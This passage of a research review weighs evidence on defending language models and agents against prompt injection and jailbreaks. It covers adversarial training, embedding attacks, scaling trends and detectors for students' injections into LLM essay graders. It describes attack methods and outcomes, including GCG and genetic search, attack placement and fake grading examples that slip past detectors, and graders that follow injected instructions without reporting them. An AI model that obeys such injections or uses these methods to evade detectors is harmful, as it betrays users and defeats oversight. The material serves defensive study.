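Here *m<sub>i</sub>* is the margin, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. μ<sub>B</sub> and σ<sub>B</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of the margin across the training batch. A small margin means the model could easily give the wrong answer, so the example gets a larger β and more influence. The tanh function keeps extreme examples from dominating. With λ at 1, β would stay between 0.37 and 2.7 times its base value β₀.

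The harder answers helped against handwritten attacks. Going back to template data raised the attack success rate from 0% to 21.5% on InjecAgent, a test of agents with tools, and from 8% to 24% on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several documents.

There is less evidence on how LocalAlign performs against optimised attacks. An adaptive version of GCG succeeded 0.48% of the time against LocalAlign and 2.40% against Meta-SecAlign, which match one and five successes out of 208. LocalAlign looks like a low-compute improvement on template-based training, but not yet a substitute for training on attacks found by search.

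### Attacking embeddings instead of words

Another way to save computing is to attack a model's embeddings instead of searching for text. Xhonneux and colleagues add a small change δ to the embeddings of a harmful request and update it repeatedly:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_{\delta}\log \pi_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

The gradient shows how to change each number to make the forbidden answer *ŷ* more likely, and α sets the size of the step. A limit on δ keeps the embeddings close to the originals. The defender then trains the model to refuse despite the change.

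Each ten-step attack takes 20 passes through the model, 128.5 times fewer than the 2,570 passes for the token search in R2D2, an earlier form of adversarial training. The rest of the 299-fold reduction across the whole training run came from using fewer training examples.

Training on embedding attacks also protected against text attacks, the only kind a real attacker can send. On 40 harmful requests, jailbreaks from the search method PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against a model trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against a similar model trained on embedding attacks. The same fine-tuning without attacks brought no improvement.

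Chen and colleagues couldn't reproduce this success for prompt injection. They inserted ten adjustable embeddings into each templated injection and optimised them for five or ten steps, but no version defended against static attacks better than training on plain templates did. The two versions with the best static results also scored 25.9% and 38.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 46.7% for plain templates.

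The static results are a poor reason to reject training on embedding attacks. Training on SecPO's searched attacks with DPO also looked slightly worse than training on templates in static tests, yet it did far better against adaptive attacks, and training on embedding attacks might have helped there too. The loss of general ability is a better reason to reject these versions.

Xhonneux and colleagues also had an easier goal. They trained their models to give the same refusal to every harmful request, which isn't enough against injections. This could explain why the method hasn't carried over to injections, though Chen and colleagues tried only six versions of it on one model.

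### What changes with model size

In 2024, Howe, Zajac and colleagues at FAR AI, a research group in Berkeley, studied the effect of size directly in *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*. They used Pythia, a family of open models that differ in size but share the same training data and procedure. They trained the models on simple classification tasks, such as identifying spam, and used GCG to add ten tokens that would make them choose the wrong label.

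Larger models tended to be harder to attack, but the effect was weak and noisy. Starting from a slightly different pretraining checkpoint of the same model could affect robustness as much as a tenfold change in size. The pattern was clearer with adversarial training, where larger models needed fewer attacked examples to become robust. The adversarial training experiments only covered models up to 909 million parameters.

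A later version, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024; presented at a conference in 2025), extended the adversarial training to models with 11.6 billion parameters and added the Qwen2.5 family. It covered six classification tasks and one in which models wrote answers. Size alone still gave no reliable protection. On movie reviews, GCG attacks almost always succeeded against the smallest Pythia model and succeeded less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

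Adversarial training worked at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing in total, because they use more computing on each example. For instance, if a model ten times larger needed half as many examples, training it would still take about five times as much computing.

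In the 2024 experiments, eight rounds of adversarial training on a model with 17.6 million parameters gave better protection than four rounds on one with 44.7 million, and used slightly less computing. A larger model is therefore a better choice for developers who are short of attacks to train on than for those who are short of GPU time. Developers whose models already resist most injections have few such attacks, but finding new ones also requires running the larger model many times.

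Results on attacks not used in training are mixed. After training on GCG, Pythia models of every size also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack. When the attacker moved the attack text from the end of the prompt to 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted attack text at the beginning of the prompt. This matters for prompt injection because the attacker can often choose where in a document to put the text.

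The two versions of the study report different results for training on a weak attack made of random tokens. In the first, models with over 100 million parameters became much more resistant to GCG, while GCG still succeeded against smaller ones about 70% of the time. In the second, the smaller models improved more than the larger ones. Size seems to help models resist some attacks that differ from the one used in training, but not all of them.

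### When both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues also measured how quickly an attacker's costs rise as the defender spends more on training. For each model size, they plotted the defender's computing, *D*, against the computing *A* an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. On logarithmic scales, the trend is roughly a straight line, which means:

$$A\propto D^{s}$$

If the slope *s* is 1, the attacker has to double their computing each time the defender does to keep the same success rate. If the slope is 0.5, a defender who uses 100 times as much computing forces the attacker to use only ten times as much. The slope was below 1 for every Pythia model in the spam test, so attackers gained whenever both sides doubled their computing. The defender did worse when the attack differed from the one used in training.

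Larger models favoured the defender, since attacking them took more computing for any given amount used in training. Howe and colleagues suggest that attack could eventually require more computing than defence if this continues, but that extrapolates well beyond the models they tested.

The defender trains a model once, while GCG needs a new search for each text it attacks, so a slope below 1 also doesn't mean that the attacker's total cost is lower. Even if each doubling favours the attacker, the defender could still make it unprofitable to attack thousands of separate targets.

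However, *A* includes the compute used to run the target model, which a real attacker may not have to supply. When someone emails an agent, for example, the agent's owner supplies the compute to read the message. Before adversarial training, Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of attempts to break, so attacking the larger ones took more compute mainly because each attempt ran a larger model. Larger models would be hardly any harder to break for an attacker who didn't have to supply that compute.

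These classifiers also had a much simpler job than an agent, because they only chose between two labels and didn't have to finish a user's task while ignoring an injection. The results probably apply best to detectors, which also sort text into categories. The slope could change if finding training attacks took less compute, and Howe and colleagues mention embedding attacks as one possible method.

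### Comparing recent models

In He and colleagues' 2026 tests of agents with no added defence, the Genetic search succeeded in 17.5% of cases on Llama-3.1-8B, 70% on Qwen3.6-27B and 92.5% on GPT-OSS-20B. These results don't establish that larger models are easier to attack, because the models come from three companies and differ in their training data, safety training and experience with tools. The success rate also doesn't rise consistently with size, since it was higher on the 20-billion-parameter model than on the 27-billion one.

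Ability is another complication. An attack on an agent succeeds only if the model follows the injection and then manages to carry it out:

$$\text{ASR}=P(\text{follows})\times P(\text{completes}\mid\text{follows})$$

If a weak agent follows half of the injections but completes only 35% of the injected tasks it attempts, the attack success rate is 17.5%. A more capable agent that follows the same half is no easier to fool, but if it completes 95% of those tasks, the rate rises to 47.5%.

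Llama-3.1-8B probably benefited from this effect, as it completed only about 40% of the ordinary AgentDojo tasks. On SEP, where the injected tasks are much simpler, Chen and colleagues' version of the same search succeeded in every case against both the undefended Llama model and Qwen3.6-27B. Their search had more attempts, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the smaller model being naturally resistant.

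Comparing each model before and after adversarial training avoids some of these problems, but SecPO's results still can't isolate the effect of size, because only the smaller of its two models was trained on attacks made for it. A fairer test would apply the same training and attacks to models of several sizes from one family, as FAR AI did with Pythia.

Training can make up for a large difference in model size. On AgentDojo, SecPO's Qwen3.6-27B did about as well as GPT-5.5, which has several proprietary defences and is, Chen and colleagues believe, at least 100 times larger.

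## What a single grading dataset can show

The claim that adversarial training is "scalable and effective" comes from AEGIS, which Liu and colleagues tested on 243 essays from one university course, 143 with injections and 100 clean. (One passage of the paper gives 147 with injections.) They trained AEGIS on 50 other essays, all written by GPT, so its detection prompts were not developed on the test essays. SecPO's developers tested it on several benchmarks, one of which has 1,838 agent cases.

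### How the course produced the attacks

Hung-yi Lee, a co-author of AEGIS, taught the course, "Introduction to Generative AI", in spring 2024. About 80% of the students came from electrical engineering and computer science, and most of the rest from liberal arts. GPT-4-turbo marked six assignments, but only one asked for essays, so AEGIS's test essays almost certainly come from that assignment.

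In the course Chiang and colleagues describe, students had the full grading prompt and could run their work through the grader about 80 times in two weeks for free. They saw its written evaluation each time and handed in the one they liked best. The staff didn't ban prompt injections, because they considered the grader's weaknesses a suitable topic for the course.

Few benchmarks have attacks this realistic. Hundreds of people with marks at stake revised their injections after seeing the grader's responses, so they were adaptive attackers against that grader. Some said they did it because it seemed the grader would not give full marks.

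Chiang and colleagues reran five of the submissions 20 times each. One averaged 3.6 out of 10, while two others got the same score every time, one full marks and the other 94 out of 10.

The course was also unusual in not banning injections, so students had little reason to hide what they were doing. In a course that punishes cheating, fewer students would probably try, and those who did would have more reason to write something a detector would miss. In this course, 51% of the engineering and computer science students tried an injection at some point, compared with 27% of the liberal arts students. Chiang and colleagues warn that other courses may not see such high rates.

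The assignment told students to write their essays with an LLM, so AEGIS's training and test essays are more alike than the labels "GPT-written" and "student" suggest. The results may not hold for essays that students write themselves. Four of the five submissions that Chiang and colleagues print contain no essay, and a detector could catch some of these just by noticing that the essay is missing. Liu and colleagues don't say how many of their 143 cases lack an essay.

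### Sampling error

A different set of essays from the same course would have given slightly different results. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent essays, the usual 95% margin of error is:

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table applies this to AEGIS after eight rounds and to the human-written detection prompt.

| Measure | AEGIS | Human-written prompt | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
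| True positive rate (143 essays) | 84% ± 6 | 64% ± 8 | +20 ± 10 |
| True negative rate (100 essays) | 89% ± 6 | 91% ± 6 | −2 ± 8 |

The true positive rate (TPR) clearly improved, but the change in the true negative rate (TNR) could be anything from a 10-point loss to a 6-point gain. Liu and colleagues ran each test three times, but this does little to reduce the error in these estimates because every run used the same essays.

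The last column is calculated as if the two results came from separate samples. Both detectors were tested on the same essays, so an essay-by-essay comparison would probably give narrower margins, but the paper reports only totals. The gain between rounds four and eight is 6 points, with a margin of about 9 calculated the same way, so it's unclear whether the last four rounds helped.

The formula also assumes that every essay is an independent attack. But classmates may share tricks, and one student may account for two cases because the assignment asked for one essay in English and one in Chinese. A detector that catches one copy of a trick will probably catch the others, so ten copies provide little more evidence than one.

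The 20-point gain would no longer be statistically clear if the 143 essays amounted to fewer than about 35 independent attacks. Liu and colleagues write that the essays contain a wide variety of injections, but they don't count the strategies. The method He and colleagues used to measure coverage in PIPETTE could help settle this.

### How the choice of attacks affects the comparison

Liu and colleagues chose injections that had earned full marks without being caught by "the defense". This is reasonable because an injection that never works does little harm. But if the earlier defence resembled the human-written prompt, the selection would have removed the attacks that the prompt is best at catching, which could make the prompt look worse than it is.

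The paper doesn't identify the earlier defence. The human-written prompt catches 64% of the chosen attacks, so the earlier defence can't have been exactly that prompt on the same model.

"Full marks" may also be a weak criterion. If the selection used the marks that students handed in, an injection had to work only once in about 80 tries. An injection that worked 3% of the time would have had a 91% chance of succeeding at least once.

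The human-written prompt in AEGIS covers only the essay, so it is a weaker baseline than the check the course used, which also gave GPT-4 the grader's written evaluation. That evaluation can help reveal an attack. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) found in *Important You should give me full credits!* that when an injection succeeded, the grader's explanation often mentioned following the new instruction. AEGIS's lead over the human-written prompt therefore doesn't show that it would beat the course's check.

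A more serious gap is that the paper reports no new attack on the final detection prompt. Each round of AEGIS ends with the defender's turn, so the attacker never responds to the last prompt. The published scores for the generated attacks come from running them against the human-written prompt. One more attacker's turn against the round-eight prompt would have been an easy test to add.

### How many flags would be right

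How likely a flagged essay is to contain an injection depends on how many students cheat as well as on the detector. If *q* is the share of essays with an injection, then:

$$P(\text{injection}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\text{TPR}\times q}{\text{TPR}\times q+(1-\text{TNR})(1-q)}$$

The table applies AEGIS's rates to 1,000 essays. The second row uses the share of liberal arts students who tried an injection during the course, and the third uses the share of all students who tried one on the essay assignment.

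| Essays with an injection | Injections caught | Honest students flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 17 | 108 | 13% |
| 270 (27%) | 227 | 80 | 74% |
| 440 (44%) | 370 | 62 | 86% |

About six in seven of AEGIS's flags would have been right on the course's own essay assignment, but only about one in seven would be right in a class where 2% of students cheat. The human-written prompt would do about as badly in that class, catching 13 injections and flagging 88 honest students. An AEGIS flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about 12% of the essays contain an injection.

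The TNR matters most when cheating is rare, and it is estimated from the least data. Its margin of error means that AEGIS could flag between about 50 and 170 honest students in the 2% example. Narrowing that margin to 2 points would take about 940 clean essays, which a course with 1,028 students writing two essays each probably produced.

Checking the flags would also take a lot of staff time. In the 2% example, someone would have to read 125 of the 1,000 essays, or 12.5%. For comparison, *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.5% of essays in Estonia's upper secondary exam in 2023, and 8.5% in 2024, needed a third marker because the first two disagreed.

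### Other studies of cheating automatic graders

Two other studies trained defences for automatic graders. Anghel, Craciun and colleagues (*SteadyEval*, 2026) trained a filter that removes injections from exam answers before an LLM marks them. Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (*Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, 2025) trained a medical exam grader to reject bluffed answers.

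Li and colleagues tested warnings and existing detectors without training anything. Karjus and colleagues measured the effect of an injection with no defence in place, as did Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) in *This is an Excellent Paper*, a report from the Wharton School.

| Material | Attacks | Defence | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 243 essays from a Taiwanese course (AEGIS) | 143 injections by students | Detection prompt trained on generated attacks | Flags 84% of injected essays and 11% of clean ones |
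| 428 answers from two Romanian exams (SteadyEval) | Four templates | Filter trained on the same four templates | Average inflation falls from 1.23 points to −0.05 on a 10-point scale |
| 36,735 answers from a North American medical exam | Three simulated kinds of bluff | Grader trained on all three | Accepts 2–4% of bluffs, down from 6–44% |
| 3,000 answers in four subjects | Three kinds of injection | Warnings and existing detectors | Best detector flags 78–94% of injected answers |
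| 144 student and research papers | Two injections, each in three positions | None | Inflation of 2.6 percentage points on leading models and nearly 20 on a small one |
| 100 Estonian school essays | One sentence | None | Average gain of 6.43 points out of 27 |

None of these five studies trained a detection prompt against attacks that kept changing, so none directly confirms the AEGIS result. AEGIS also has the most realistic attacks of the six. Most of the other studies have more essays or answers, but all five reuse a few injections or simulate the cheating.

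SteadyEval's near-zero average inflation makes its filter look better than it is. Anghel and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it raised the mark by at least two points. The filter cut the success rate of fake marking policies from 53.9% to 27.0%, but it cut the rate for direct demands for full marks only from 41.5% to 35.9%. The rate for role-play rose slightly, from 33.2% to 34.7%.

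The average change in marks was close to zero because rises and falls cancelled out. Individual changes were about as spread out with the filter as without it.

The test was also easy, because the filter had trained on the same exams and the same four templates that it later faced, and three of the templates were enclosed in a label that identified them as an attack. Even with these advantages, the filter made the marking of clean networking answers less accurate, raising their average distance from the human marks from 2.59 to 3.27 points. On the machine learning exam, that distance fell from 2.81 to 2.25. Anghel and colleagues call the filter a proof of concept and recommend testing it on separate data.

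The medical study did test whether training helps against a strategy the grader hasn't seen. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues trained the grader on two of the three kinds of bluff and tested it on the third. The table shows how often the grader accepted a bluff as a correct answer.

| Kind of bluff | No adversarial training | Trained on all three | Trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
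| Summary of the patient's case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Several answers at once, some of them wrong | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

Training on other kinds of bluff gave most of the benefit in two of the three cases and none in the first. It's hard to see a rule behind this. Training on case summaries didn't help against copied words, even though both reuse the question's text.

Training on the two weaker kinds of bluff produced the largest drop for an unseen kind. This doesn't fit well with Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues' conclusion that strong examples make the best training material.

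This is encouraging evidence that protection can extend to new strategies, but it applies to LLM graders only indirectly. The medical grader compares each answer with answers people have already marked. It doesn't follow instructions, so an injection can't hijack it. The researchers also simulated the bluffs and used the same 71 questions for training and testing. They found signs of overfitting to the strategies used in training and caution that the results may not carry over to other subjects.

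Given 100 bluffs of each kind, GPT-4 without any adversarial training accepted 11% of the copied words, 3% of the summaries and 1% of the multiple answers. It did at least as well as the trained grader on the last two.

### How much depends on the attacks and the grader

A detector's score can vary widely with the attacks used to test it. Li and colleagues found that a detector called OSS-Guard flagged 95.8% of answers with handwritten injections. It flagged only 6.5% when an LLM had refined the injection by search, and 3.3% when the injection was a long series of fake grading examples. If it had been tested only on handwritten injections, it would have looked excellent. AEGIS's 84% could likewise be specific to what these students wrote.

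The grading model matters just as much. In the Wharton tests, injections had almost no effect on Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro raised the marks of long research papers by more than 10 percentage points when a wordy injection came at the beginning or in the middle, but not at the end. GPT-4o mini was most vulnerable when the injection came at the end. The single sentence in the Estonian study raised GPT-4.1's marks for all 100 essays, by 2 to 16 points out of 27.

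Changing the documents can also change the result. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, a 2026 study of LLMs reviewing research papers, found that injections generally worked best on papers from a 2022 conference and worst on papers from a 2025 one. The study also found that an injection's wording had the largest effect on its success, and that its position mattered too.

Some reported success rates also include ordinary variation in marking. Li and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 56.9% across five graders, but they count any rise in the mark as a success. On one set of answers, an injection counted as a success against GPT-5-mini 28% of the time but raised the average mark by only 1.4% of the scale. Some of those marks might have gone up without the injection. About 150 students in the Taiwanese course complained that the same work could get a different mark each time.

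AEGIS's default model, GPT-4.1-mini, is small and no longer recent. A university with a more resistant grader would have less need for a detector to protect its marks, at least from simple injections, but it might still want one to find out who is cheating. The leading models in the Wharton tests mentioned the injection in only 1.4% of trials, so Wanjura and colleagues advise against relying on a grader to report attempts.

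### Training and testing in different domains

AEGIS's training and test data differ in who wrote the attacks, but the task and the attacker's goal are the same in both. The final detection prompt reflects this by instructing the LLM to look for anything that might influence the marking, such as requests for a particular score or for attention only to the essay's strengths. An email that asks an agent to forward a file contains nothing that would influence marking.

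The prompt might not even suit another teacher's grader. It has the LLM examine all the preceding text, including any instructions around the essay. A teacher's marking instructions are meant to influence the mark, so the LLM could wrongly flag a rubric that is worded differently.

A developer could run AEGIS for another application, but would first need a new way to score attacks, because the current method measures how many marks an attack gains.

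Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that assignment grading may not capture the diversity of real security-sensitive tasks, or show that their method generalises to them. They don't include this caveat in the abstract, where they call adversarial training scalable and effective.

Other studies test generalisation more directly by using different tasks for training and testing. For example, Chen and colleagues trained SecPO on single requests and tested it on agents.

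The nearest equivalent for graders is Li and colleagues' test of PIGuard. PIGuard's developers trained it on general examples of prompt injection, and Li and colleagues didn't adapt it to grading. It flagged 94% of answers with handwritten injections, 88% of those with the refined injection and 78% of those with fake grading examples. The published accuracy figures imply that it let through about 99.5% of clean answers.

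PIGuard would catch about 18 of the 20 injections in the 2% example at the middle of those three detection rates, and would flag four or five honest students, compared with 108 for AEGIS. But the two tests aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues tested thousands of answers, but the handwritten injections came from five templates and the search produced a single text to reuse across questions. PIGuard also did badly when Nasr and colleagues searched for injections that could get past it. Liu and colleagues didn't include PIGuard among their baselines, so it's unclear which detector would catch more of the students' injections.
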